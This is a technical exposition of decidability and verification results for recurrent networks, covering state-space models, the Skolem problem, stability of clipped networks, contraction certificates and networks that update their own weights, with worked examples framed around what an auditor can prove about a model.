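Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models, which researchers have put forward as an alternative to transformers for long sequences. Each layer of such a model has its own state, and the new state is always a linear function of the old one. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, write the update as

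h_t = gate(x_t) h_{t-1} + inc(x_t)

Here gate(x_t) is a matrix and inc(x_t) is a vector, and both depend only on the current input. A small feed-forward ReLU network then turns h_t and x_t into the layer's output, which becomes the next layer's input at the same step. The ReLU network does not feed back into h, so within a layer no activation function acts on the state between steps.

In a time-invariant model, the gate is the same matrix A for every input, so the model has to treat its old state in the same way after every symbol. In a diagonal gated model such as Mamba, the gate can vary with the input, but it multiplies each unit of the state by its own factor without mixing units. A gated unit can therefore keep its value through a sentence and drop it at the full stop, by using a factor of 1 for most symbols and 0 for the full stop.

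Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation doesn't carry over directly to either kind. In their network, the top bit of a stack determines the next operation on that stack, but in a state-space layer the state can't influence its own gate. Alsmann and Lange avoid this problem by listing every step of a supposed run of a machine in the input, so the model only has to check the list.

### Two-counter machines

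Their proof uses a simpler machine than Turing's. A two-counter machine, or Minsky machine, has finitely many states and two counters, each holding a natural number. In some states, the machine adds 1 to a particular counter and moves to a given next state. In the others, it checks whether a particular counter is zero. If so, it moves to one state, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from that counter and moves to another. The machine starts with both counters at zero, and a run is accepting if it ends in a designated final state.

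Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it has an accepting run. Two counters can replace a tape because one number can hold a stack of bits, written in binary. Pushing a bit doubles the number and adds 1 if the bit is 1, and popping a bit halves the number, rounding down. A machine can double or halve a counter by counting into a spare one. The two stacks that represent the tape and the spare need three counters, but a single counter can hold their values a, b and c as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. Adding 1 to b then means multiplying by 3, using the second counter as scratch space. The simulation is extremely slow, but this doesn't affect the undecidability result.

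A small example has three states, A, B and F, and uses only one of its counters:

- In state A, add 1 to the counter and go to B.
- In state B, if the counter is above zero, subtract 1 and stay in B.
- In state B, if the counter is zero, go to F, the final state.

Its only accepting run has three steps: add, subtract, then find zero.

### Checking a supposed run

Each input symbol names an action and the state that follows it. The run above becomes the input (add, B), (subtract, B), (zero, F). The model can also receive false runs, such as (add, B), (zero, F), and must reject them.

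Alsmann and Lange's model has three layers. The first tracks the counters by turning "add" into +1, "subtract" into −1 and "zero" into 0, and summing these numbers with a gate of 1. It needs no activation function because it applies the listed actions without checking whether they were allowed.

The second layer recovers the previous state, which it needs because a rule links two consecutive states. For each machine state it has a unit that follows

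r_t = r_{t-1}/4 + x_t

where x_t is 1 if the current symbol names that state and 0 otherwise. The value of r_t depends on the whole history, but its size reveals the last two entries:

| Value of r_t | Machine in this state before the step? | Machine in this state after the step? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/12 | No | No |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | Yes | No |
| 1 to 13/12 | No | Yes |
| 5/4 to 4/3 | Yes | Yes |

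These ranges have gaps between them, so a ReLU network can tell them apart. At the start, A's unit is 1 and the other two are 0. The example run then gives:

| Step | Symbol | Counter | A's unit | B's unit | Previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (add, B) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | A |
| 2 | (subtract, B) | 0 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | B |
| 3 | (zero, F) | 0 | 0.015625 | 0.3125 | B |

The second layer's ReLU network checks each step. It outputs 0 if the machine has a rule matching the step's previous state, action and next state, and if the counter is at least zero after a subtraction and exactly zero after a zero test. Otherwise it outputs a positive number. All three steps in the table pass. In the false run (add, B), (zero, F), the counter is still 1 at the zero test, so the second step fails. The one-symbol input (zero, F) fails because the machine has no such rule in state A.

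The third layer adds up these outputs, which are never negative, so a later step can't cancel an earlier error. After the last symbol, the model accepts if the total is zero and the last named state is F.

The model therefore accepts some input exactly when the two-counter machine has an accepting run, so satisfiability is undecidable for state-space models. Every gate in the construction multiplies each unit by a constant 0, 1/4 or 1, so the model is both time-invariant and diagonal. The theorem therefore holds for both classes of model. Three layers are enough for any two-counter machine, and their width grows in proportion to its number of states.

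### Guaranteed to stop, and still undecidable

A state-space model does a fixed amount of work for each symbol and stops when the input ends, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Running it on an input shows whether it accepts that input.

Satisfiability is still undecidable because it concerns infinitely many inputs, and no computable function of the model's size bounds the length of the shortest accepted input. If a two-counter machine takes 10^100 steps to reach its final state, the corresponding model rejects every input shorter than 10^100 symbols and accepts one of exactly that length. State-space models are therefore another counterexample to Melo and colleagues' claim about guaranteed halting.

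The result applies to ordinary safety claims. Alsmann and Lange give the example of an auditor who wants to show that a model rejects every input containing a symbol from some suspicious set. If the set includes the whole alphabet, the claim is that the model accepts nothing, so a method that could decide every such claim would also decide satisfiability.

### How little precision the proof needs

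The undecidability proof still works if the model's numbers have a limited number of bits, provided that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. After n steps, a counter is at most n, so storing it takes about log2 n bits, which is about 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. The third layer's error total grows at most in proportion to n, so the number of bits it needs also grows at most logarithmically.

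In exact arithmetic, the second layer's units gain two more binary digits at every step, but the model uses only the first few, so the rest can be rounded away. Alsmann and Lange show that six bits are enough to recover the previous state. Siegelmann and Sontag's network, by contrast, may return to any cell of its tape, so it needs two million bits for a tape of a million cells.

The limited precision of real hardware is therefore a weaker objection to this theorem than to Siegelmann and Sontag's. Counters stored as 64-bit integers would be enough to check runs of more than 10^18 steps without error. Any fixed number of bits makes the question decidable, but the model would still behave as the proof describes on any input that a real system could read.

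### Limiting the input or the precision

Deployed models usually have a maximum context length, and developers often quantise them, storing each number in a few bits. Alsmann and Lange work out how hard satisfiability is under either restriction. One row of their results uses a further complexity class, EXPSPACE, which contains the questions an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory.

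| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal gated models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision grows logarithmically with input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Maximum input length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximum input length, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |
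| Number of bits part of the question, in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits part of the question, in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

If the maximum input length is given in unary, the problem is in NP because an accepted input is its own certificate. The hardness proof uses a one-layer model that only adds. The proof reduces from the NP-complete problem of choosing columns of a matrix, each at most once, so that they sum to a given vector. For a matrix with the single row 4, 7, 9 and the target 13, the input "1, 3" selects the first and third columns, and the state reaches 4 + 9 = 13. Other units count how many times each column appears in the input. The model accepts if the sum equals the target and no count exceeds 1. No known method for choosing the columns is always fast when the matrix has many rows and columns.

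If the length limit is written in binary, the certificate can be exponentially long, so the same argument shows only that the problem is in NEXP. With fixed precision, the model has finitely many states, and they can be searched in polynomial space, so the problem is in PSPACE.

To show that diagonal gated models can be this hard, Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of temporal logic into them. These formulas describe finite sequences with words such as "next" and "until", and deciding whether any sequence satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete. The model reads the sequence backwards, with a unit for each part of the formula. "p until q" holds at a position if q holds there, or if p holds there and "p until q" holds at the next position. Since the model has just processed the next position, the unit can follow

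u_t = p_t u_{t-1} + q_t

where p_t and q_t are 1 if p and q hold at the current position and 0 otherwise. The gate p_t has to depend on the input, because the unit must forget its value when p fails. As Alsmann and Lange write the update, u grows by 1 at every step where p and q both hold, and they cap only the layer's output, not u itself. Setting the gate to 0 whenever q holds keeps u at 0 or 1, so the claim that six bits are enough survives. Quantising a gated model to 8 bits therefore makes satisfiability decidable, but in the worst case still intractable unless P = PSPACE.

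This translation fails for a time-invariant model, which can't erase its state in response to a particular input. The additive proof shows NP-hardness when the number of bits is part of the problem's input, but it doesn't cover a constant number of bits because it needs enough bits to hold the sums. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant models are easier to analyse or whether a better proof would show that they are just as hard.

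### When the input never changes

Time-invariant models lead to an unsolved problem even if every input symbol is the same. The update is then h_t = A h_{t-1} + b, and adding a unit that always equals 1 absorbs b into A, giving h_t = A h_{t-1}. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the units and all the numbers are integers. No one knows whether an algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether the output is ever exactly zero.

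Mathematicians call this the Skolem problem and usually state it for linear recurrence sequences, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous d terms. The smallest such d is the sequence's order. The Fibonacci sequence has order 2, and a model can generate it by keeping the last two terms in its state. The two versions of the problem are equivalent, as *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) notes in geometric terms. The states with output zero form a flat surface, and the question is whether the state ever reaches it.

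The expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)) is 1 when u = 0 and 0 when u is any other integer, so a state-space model can accept at exactly the steps where the output u is zero. An algorithm that decides satisfiability for one-layer, time-invariant models with a one-letter alphabet would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

Nobody knows whether the Skolem problem is decidable, which the mathematician Terence Tao called "faintly outrageous" (quoted in Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*). According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, 2026), the problem is decidable for sequences of order at most 4 and open from order 5 upwards.

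Computing a sequence's terms one by one will find a zero if there is one, but it is difficult to know when to stop. By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, a sequence has only finitely many zeros apart from any that recur at regular intervals, but no known proof gives a way to compute where the last of these finitely many zeros is. At low orders, a theorem by Alan Baker limits how nearly the largest parts of a term can cancel, which gives a computable point after which no zero is possible. *On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) presents a fast randomised algorithm for order at most 4. The algorithm never misses a zero, but with small probability it may report one that doesn't exist.

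### A sequence that nobody can settle

Bacik and colleagues give a sequence of order 6 for which the answer is unknown. One can write it as

u_n = 65^(n/2) × (4 cos(nα) + 8 cos(nβ)) + n

where α is about 119.7° and β about 7.1°. Every term is an integer, and the first few are 12, 49, 374, 6003, 21520 and 150773. A term can be zero only if the two cosines cancel almost perfectly, leaving just enough to offset n.

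One way to prove that a sequence never reaches zero is to find a number m that divides none of its terms. Bacik and colleagues prove that every m divides some term of this sequence, so this method can't work here. Another is to find an invariant that excludes zero. They ran an algorithm that searches for such invariants described by polynomial inequalities, and it established that none exists for this sequence.

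Methods based on arithmetic modulo powers of 17 show that the sequence has no zero up to n = 10^1000 and at most one after that. Running the recurrence that far would be impossible because the last term has roughly 10^1000 digits. Changing the 8 in the formula to 4 turns the sum of cosines into a product of two cosines. Baker's theorem then applies to each factor, and a computation confirms that the sequence is never zero.

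Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) show in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* that the problem is decidable for every order if a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture on the gaps between prime numbers is true. In that case, if H, the largest number in a sequence's description, is sufficiently large, a sequence without regularly recurring zeros can reach zero only before step e^(e^(10 H log H)). Even at H = 10, this formula gives e^(10^100), far too many steps to check.

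A different method covers sequences whose matrix A has no repeated eigenvalues (the factors by which A stretches certain directions). It extends the sequence backwards as well as forwards and searches in parallel for a zero and for a number m that divides no term. As Bacik explains, this method also relies on unproved conjectures, but only to guarantee that it finishes. Any answer it gives is correct even if the conjectures are false, so an auditor would find it more useful than an algorithm whose answers might be wrong.

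### Thresholds, rounding and shrinking states

An auditor is more likely to ask whether an output stays above a threshold than whether it is ever exactly zero. The corresponding question for linear recurrence sequences is the Positivity problem, which asks whether every term is at least zero. It is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, because an integer sequence u_n avoids zero exactly when u_n² − 1 is never negative, and u_n² − 1 is also a linear recurrence sequence, though usually of higher order. The Positivity problem is decidable for sequences of order up to 5. Bacik and colleagues describe a sequence of order 10 whose terms are non-negative up to n = 1,000,000 and certainly positive from some point on, but there is no known proof of where that point is.

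With exact arithmetic, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether repeatedly multiplying one given state by A ever produces another. Bacik and colleagues report that rounding to floating-point numbers after each step makes this question undecidable for matrices with negative entries. The floating-point numbers in this result have a limited number of significant digits but an unbounded exponent, so the system still has infinitely many states.

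Many practical questions are easier because they allow some margin. Dividing the nth term of the order-6 sequence by 10^n gives another linear recurrence with zeros at the same steps, so whether it ever reaches exactly zero is just as hard to determine. But its terms shrink, because 65^(1/2) is about 8.06, which is less than 10, and from n = 33 onwards all are smaller than 0.01 in size. An auditor therefore only has to compute the first 33 terms to find out whether the output ever exceeds 0.01.

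## Whether a recurrent network settles down

The shrinking sequence at the end of the previous section was easy to check because its state fades towards zero. An auditor would like to know from the weights alone whether a network's state always does this. Consider a network without inputs or biases,

x_{t+1} = σ(A x_t)

where σ clips each coordinate to between −1 and 1, and A is a matrix of rational numbers. Zero is a rest state, because a network that starts there stays there. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, ask whether all other starting states lead there too. They prove, as Eduardo Sontag had conjectured, that no algorithm can decide any of these four properties for every A:

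- **Global convergence:** every trajectory approaches zero.
- **Global asymptotic stability:** every trajectory approaches zero, and those that start close enough to zero also stay close to it.
- **Mortality:** every trajectory reaches exactly zero at some step.
- **Nilpotence:** for some number k, every trajectory is at zero after k steps.

Without the clipping, the question would be easy. The state of x_{t+1} = A x_t always approaches zero exactly when all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. Clipping can create new rest states, as in this two-unit network:

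x1 ← σ(2x1 − x2)

x2 ← σ(4x1 − 2x2)

Without clipping, every state reaches zero within two steps. For example, (1, 1) goes to (1, 2) and then to (0, 0). With clipping, (1, 2) becomes (1, 1), so a network that starts at (1, 1) stays there. Blondel and colleagues show that all four properties remain undecidable even for networks that would always reach zero within n steps without clipping, where n is the number of units.

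### All starting states at once

Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether a network settles from one given starting state. Their proof only has to control the trajectory that starts from the encoded tape, whereas a proof about all starting states has to control every trajectory. If the network must settle from every starting state when a machine M halts, then even points that encode no tape must go to zero. So must points that encode M in a configuration it would never reach from its normal start, even though M might loop forever from one of those.

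Blondel and colleagues therefore use a different undecidable question, whether a given Turing machine halts from every configuration. A configuration is a combination of internal state and tape contents, and the tape may contain infinitely many symbols. P. K. Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide this question.

Their construction has four main numbers. Two of them hold the tape and the machine's state, much as in the earlier simulations. The third, e, is zero as long as the leading digits are valid and M has not halted, and positive otherwise. The fourth, z, keeps the simulation running. It starts at 1 in a proper simulation, and once it reaches 0 the network sets everything else to zero. While e is zero, z follows

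z ← σ(2σ(z) − σ(2z))

For z between 0 and 1/2 this gives 0, and for z between 1/2 and 1 it gives 2z − 1. A value of exactly 1 therefore stays at 1, but any shortfall from 1 doubles at each step until z reaches 0. If e is 0.1 once and zero from then on, z drops from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

A trajectory can avoid zero only if z stays at 1 forever, or at −1 in a mirror image of the same computation. This requires e to stay at zero, so M must run forever from some configuration. Every trajectory therefore reaches zero if and only if M halts from every configuration. The flag in Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's network only had to keep invalid points out of a target region, whereas z must also bring them to rest. The network also multiplies each bias in the simulation by z, so it needs no constant terms. One large matrix then holds all the layers of the simulation, and each layer takes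 one time step.

Global asymptotic stability is semi-decidable. An algorithm first checks that all eigenvalues of A have absolute value less than 1. It then computes the set of states the network can reach after one step, two steps and so on. If this set ever lies strictly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, no later step clips anything, and the eigenvalue condition guarantees convergence. This eventually happens for every stable network.

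In most earlier sections, a search could confirm bad behaviour but not good behaviour. Here, a search can confirm stability, but no procedure can confirm every case of instability. A repeating cycle other than resting at zero would be evidence of instability, but Blondel and colleagues deduce that some unstable networks have no such cycle. An auditor who looks for both a cycle and a proof of stability could therefore search forever without finding either.

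A stable network can also take a very long time to settle. For infinitely many values of n, some network with n units brings every starting state to zero but needs more than 2^n steps for at least one of them. The same is true with any other computable function in place of 2^n.

The number of units in the proof grows with the size of M, and Blondel and colleagues leave open whether the problem is undecidable for some fixed number of units. If each step may apply several layers, the problem is undecidable even when the state is only three numbers. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) shows that two numbers are enough if the update may also be discontinuous.

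Stability is decidable when the matrix A is symmetric, meaning that any two units influence each other equally. In that case, the clipped network is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value less than 1, because A then shortens every vector by at least a fixed factor. The same idea gives a simple test for asymmetric networks that receive inputs.

### From unlimited time to 66 steps

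The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and standard software computes it quickly. Take a network h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b) whose activation f never increases the distance between two points. ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and clipping all have this property. Suppose the spectral norm of W is λ < 1. If two copies of the network are in states h and h' and read the same input x, then

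‖f(Wh + Ux + b) − f(Wh' + Ux + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(h − h')‖ ≤ λ‖h − h'‖

The network is a contraction, meaning that two states driven by the same inputs move closer together by at least a fixed factor at every step. This holds for any inputs, because the inputs and biases cancel when the two states are compared. If the input stays constant, the state approaches the same rest state from every starting point.

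Suppose that λ = 0.9, the network starts at zero, f(0) = 0 (as for ReLU and tanh), and Ux_t + b never has length above 1. The state then always stays within 10 of zero, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Suppose also that a second copy of the network is set to zero at some step, and both copies then receive the same 66 inputs. Their states start at most 10 apart, so they end at most 10 × 0.9^66 ≈ 0.0096 apart. All the inputs before the last 66 therefore change the network's state by less than 0.01 in total.

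Suppose an auditor wants to prove that no input of any length takes a particular unit above 5. The auditor only needs to check that no input of up to 66 steps takes it above 4.99, because the state after any longer input is within 0.01 of a state that this check covers. This reduces a claim about unlimited time to a claim about a feed-forward network with 66 copies of the recurrent step. The check may still be slow, since unrolling scales poorly with the number of steps, as Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. A later section describes the available tools.

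A margin ten times smaller adds only 22 steps to the window. A spectral norm closer to 1 lengthens the window more. With λ = 0.99 and the same inputs, the state can be as far as 100 from zero, and the window grows to 917 steps.

### Questions without a margin

The check is inconclusive if some short input takes the unit to 4.995 and none takes it above 5. The auditor then has to try a smaller margin and a longer window. If the unit can get arbitrarily close to 5 without exceeding it, no margin will be small enough.

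Some exact questions about contractions are undecidable. Post's correspondence problem, a classic undecidable problem, starts with a finite list of pairs of words. The task is to decide whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same string when the first words are joined in order as when the second words are. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), the answer is yes, because a + ba and ab + a both spell "aba".

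A ReLU network can store the two strings as fractions. Each input selects a pair, and the network pushes the pair's words onto the fronts of the two strings. It uses one unit per pair for each string and switches off the units the input does not select. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks, pushing a letter divides the old fraction by the base of the encoding. If the base is larger than the number of pairs, the spectral norm is below 1. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether the two fractions ever become exactly equal after the first input. But a check over a finite window can distinguish networks whose fractions come within 0.01 of each other from those whose fractions always stay at least 0.02 apart.

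Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability is no longer in the hardest complexity classes if the network never moves two states further apart. The network for Post's problem doesn't contradict this, because they are considering networks without inputs. That network receives its inputs one at a time, and checking whether it has reached the exact target compares all the digits of its strings at once, so it never has to magnify the deeper digits. Their condition also allows a spectral norm of exactly 1, for which the finite-window argument fails.

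### What a contraction forgets

A contraction can't hold a bit indefinitely. The two-unit network from an earlier section does hold one, which records whether it has read an odd number of 1s. When it reads a 0, the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) both stay where they are, so they remain the same distance apart however many 0s follow. A contraction would bring them closer at every step. With λ = 0.9, two states that start 10 apart are less than 0.01 apart after 66 steps. In exact arithmetic the bit survives as an ever smaller difference, but an output layer of limited steepness can't turn that difference into a clear yes or no. If the output has to stay at least a fixed distance from its threshold, only a limited number of recent symbols can matter. The network can then recognise only definite languages, as with the noisy networks that Maass and Sontag studied.

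In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) prove that a feed-forward network reading only a window of recent inputs can approximate any contracting network. Gradient descent also finds nearly the same weights for the full network and the windowed one under some conditions, including a learning rate that falls quickly enough. They conclude that if a contracting network does as well on a task as an unconstrained one, either the task doesn't need long-term memory or the unconstrained network doesn't have it.

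To measure how much constraining the weights reduced performance, they trained simple tanh networks and LSTMs first without a constraint and then with one. After each update of a simple network, they reduced the spectral norm of W to below 1 if necessary. For LSTMs they used a more complicated condition on the weights.

| Task and measure | Simple, free | Simple, constrained | LSTM, free | LSTM, constrained |
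|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting notes in Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint had little effect on performance except in the LSTM language models, where it removed most or all of the LSTM's advantage in predicting characters. An LSTM counts by keeping its forget gate at 1, and the constraint requires the gate to stay below 1. Miller and Hardt suggest that a less restrictive condition might narrow the gap. They didn't retune the constrained models, and they used small single-layer networks, so the figures are weak evidence about today's large models.

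Miller and Hardt found that the unconstrained LSTM language models behaved like contractions over blocks of about 80 to 100 steps on sequences from the data. They estimated this by using gradient ascent to search for pairs of states that stay far apart. The search can miss the worst pair, and the models might behave differently on unusual inputs, so an auditor can't use the result as a proof.

### Certificates that accept more networks

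A network can fail the spectral-norm test and still be a contraction if one measures distance differently. Consider

h1 ← f(0.5 h1 + 2 h2)

h2 ← f(0.5 h2)

A difference of 1 in h2 can become a difference of 2 in h1 one step later, and the spectral norm is about 2.1. But h2 fades by itself, and h1 then fades too. Multiplying h2 by 10 before measuring distances changes the 2 in the matrix to 0.2 and reduces the spectral norm to 0.61. The rescaled distance is between 1 and 10 times the ordinary one, so after k steps the ordinary distance is at most 10 × 0.61^k times its original value. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes such a constant in its definition of contraction, which requires the distance after k steps to be at most Kρ^k times the original, with K ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. The finite-window argument still works, but it needs a somewhat longer window.

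The square of the rescaled distance is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that decreases at every step until the system has settled. More general Lyapunov functions have the form (h − h')ᵀP(h − h'), where the matrix P can also combine different units. One can find a suitable P by solving a matrix inequality, which requires that a matrix built from W, P and some auxiliary numbers have no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed contraction factor, this problem is convex and standard solvers handle it efficiently.

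Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive such inequalities for several kinds of recurrent network. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never stretch distances and never decrease as their input increases. Conditions that use both facts hold for strictly more weight matrices than conditions that use only the first.

No condition of this kind can accept exactly the stable networks in Blondel and colleagues' class. An algorithm can check whether a suitable P exists, so a condition that did this would make stability decidable for that class, which it is not.

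### Networks that are stable by construction

Developers can also choose a formula for the weights that produces only contractions. For example,

W = 0.9 X (I + XᵀX)^(−1/2)

has a spectral norm below 0.9 for every square matrix X. With one unit, it is w = 0.9x/√(1 + x²). Training can change X freely by ordinary gradient descent, and the guarantee holds after every update. Gokhale and colleagues use the same trick inside a longer formula that produces every matrix their condition accepts, for networks that run in continuous time.

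Recurrent equilibrium networks apply this approach to a larger class. Each network connects a linear system and a nonlinear layer in a loop, and the layer's output is the solution of an equation. According to *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), these networks can represent all contracting recurrent networks and all deep feed-forward networks, and gradient descent can train them directly.

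*BoBDeLaN* points out that contraction alone doesn't make a network robust to changes in its input. The network h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + 1000 x_t halves the effect of its earlier state at each step, but changing the current input by 0.01 moves its state by 10. Recurrent equilibrium networks let a developer set a limit on this sensitivity as well.

Connecting two contractions can also remove the guarantee. Two one-unit linear networks with recurrent weight 0.5 are contractions. If each also receives the other's state as input with weight 1, a state of (1, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5) and keeps growing. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* that the guarantee still holds for one common arrangement, in which a contracting observer estimates a system's state and a contracting controller acts on the estimate.

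Revay and Manchester wrote in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that existing methods for training stable networks greatly reduced what the networks could represent. Newer methods seem to reduce it less. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Gokhale and colleagues' contracting network classifies 78.3% correctly with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier constrained design with 172,000. When both train on additional altered copies of the images, it reaches 82.3%, about the same as a version of the earlier design with 854,000 parameters. All of these models have stability constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how much less accurate they are than an unconstrained network. The task also doesn't test long-term memory, because the network receives one fixed image and runs until its state settles.

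## Networks that change their own weights

The contraction tests in the previous section use a fixed matrix W to draw conclusions about every later step. In a self-updating network, W changes while the network runs, so a test result may no longer hold after the next update. If the update rule stays the same, one can still analyse the network as a fixed recurrent system by treating the weights as part of its state.

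### One larger state

Let h_t be the network's activations, W_t its weights and m_t its optimiser variables, such as the running averages of past gradients that many training methods keep. Put them all into one list:

s_t = (h_t, W_t, m_t)

If the learning rule computes the next weights and optimiser variables from this list and the current data x_t, some fixed function F gives

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)

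This has the same form as an ordinary recurrent network. The data include any target values or rewards that the rule uses. The list should also include the random number generator's internal state if the rule draws random numbers, and a step counter if the learning rate changes over time.

Predictions about a self-updating network can be wrong if they leave out part of its state. Suppose a rule updates its momentum by m ← 0.9m + g, where g is the downhill step for the current data, and then adds m to the weight. If the weight is 1 and already fits the data exactly, g is zero. If m is 0.5, it becomes 0.45 and the weight moves to 1.45. An auditor who copied the weight but not the momentum would predict no change.

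The general results from earlier sections also apply to the larger state. A network with fixed weights is the special case in which the learning rule leaves the weights unchanged, so adding learning networks to a class can't make an undecidable question decidable. At fixed precision, s_t has finitely many possible values, so exhaustive search would work in principle.

Checking a limited number of steps becomes harder, because F multiplies weights by activations and both now vary. For a ReLU network with fixed weights, the check uses only linear inequalities once it is known which units are active. With changing weights, the inequalities are polynomials whose degree rises with the number of steps. An algorithm can still decide them if the rule uses only arithmetic and comparisons, but solvers designed for ReLU networks don't directly handle products of variables.

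### A network with one weight

Take a model that predicts y as wx and learns by gradient descent on its squared error:

w ← w − η(wx − y)x

With x = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, this becomes w ← 0.9w + 0.1y. Each update multiplies the contribution of the starting weight w_0 by 0.9, so after 44 updates it is 0.9^44 × w_0, less than 1% of w_0. Two copies that start at −10 and 10 and receive the same data are then less than 0.2 apart.

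An auditor who knows the starting weight therefore knows little about the later model without also knowing something about the data. If every y lies between −1 and 1, a weight that starts anywhere between −10 and 10 must be between −1.09 and 1.09 after 44 updates. Without a limit on y, a single example can move the weight anywhere. For instance, y = 41 moves it from 1 to 5.

Limits on y alone aren't enough, because x determines how strongly the model reacts. With x = 0, the weight never changes. With x = 5, the update is w ← −1.5w + 0.5y, so each step overshoots. Even if every y is zero, a weight that starts at 1 exceeds 57 in absolute value after ten updates.

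In a model with many weights, the data may leave some unchanged. If a model has two inputs and the second is always zero, gradient descent on this error never changes the second weight. That weight's starting value then affects the output as soon as the second input is nonzero. An audit of the starting weights is still useful for weights that stay fixed, but the auditor has to know which ones the data will change.

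### How large the state becomes

The 256-unit network from an earlier section has a state of 4,096 bits. A language model that updates all of its 7 billion 16-bit weights adds 112 billion bits to its state, about 27 million times as many. Some optimisers also store two more numbers per weight, which at the same precision would bring the total to 336 billion bits.

The larger state also weakens the earlier counting argument about comparing two strings. If the network can store information in 112 billion bits of weights, that argument only rules out comparing strings longer than 112 billion bits.

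Only the weights that change belong in the state. If a model updates a single 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers and keeps its other weights fixed, the matrix adds 262,144 bits to the state.

### Weights that follow an arbitrary timetable

The construction needs a fixed rule that determines the next weights. In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) study networks without such a rule. These networks use the same clipped units as Siegelmann and Sontag's, but each weight can change at every time step in any way that keeps it within a fixed range.

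Recurrent neural networks whose weights change over time can provably decide every set of bit strings, including sets that no Turing machine can decide. This is true even if the changing weights only switch between 0 and 1 and all the other weights are fixed rational numbers.

For any set L, the proof lists all bit strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and writes a further bit after each one, which is 1 if the string belongs to L and 0 if it doesn't. A unit's bias, which counts as one of the weights, then runs through this list, one bit per time step. A second bias marks which bits are data and which are separators. If L contains the string 1 but not the string 0, the two biases begin like this:

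| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed-weight part of the network stores the list as it arrives, searches it for the input string and returns the bit that follows it. Every string appears eventually, so the network always produces an output, but the running time grows exponentially with the length of the input.

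### Advice

Turing machines with advice help describe what these networks can do in polynomial time. Such a machine receives its input and an extra string, the advice, that depends only on the input's length. The class P/poly contains the problems that such a machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

Some undecidable questions belong to P/poly. In one example, all pairs of a Turing machine and an input are numbered, and a string of n 1s stands for the question of whether the nth machine halts on its input. There is only one such string of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough, although no algorithm can compute all of these bits. Most sets of strings are not in P/poly, because there are 2^n bit strings of length n and advice of polynomial length is too short to list a separate answer for each.

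Cabessa and Siegelmann prove that networks with changing weights decide exactly the problems in P/poly in polynomial time. They show that the networks can decide all of these problems by letting a changing bias run through the advice strings for input lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. To rule out any other problems, they encode the weights as advice. Rounding errors grow by at most a constant factor per step, so a run of p steps needs only about p bits for each weight. The advice can therefore list every weight at every step in a total length roughly proportional to p².

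The rounding argument also applies to weights that are arbitrary real numbers or take more than two values, so allowing such weights does not make the networks more powerful. A network with fixed weights is equally powerful if one of them is a real number with the right infinite sequence of digits.

### Where the extra power comes from

The proof does not involve anything resembling learning, because the biases change on a schedule that already encodes the answers and does not depend on the network's inputs or activations. Cabessa and Siegelmann acknowledge that networks with rational weights compute more than Turing machines can only if no algorithm can generate the pattern of weight changes.

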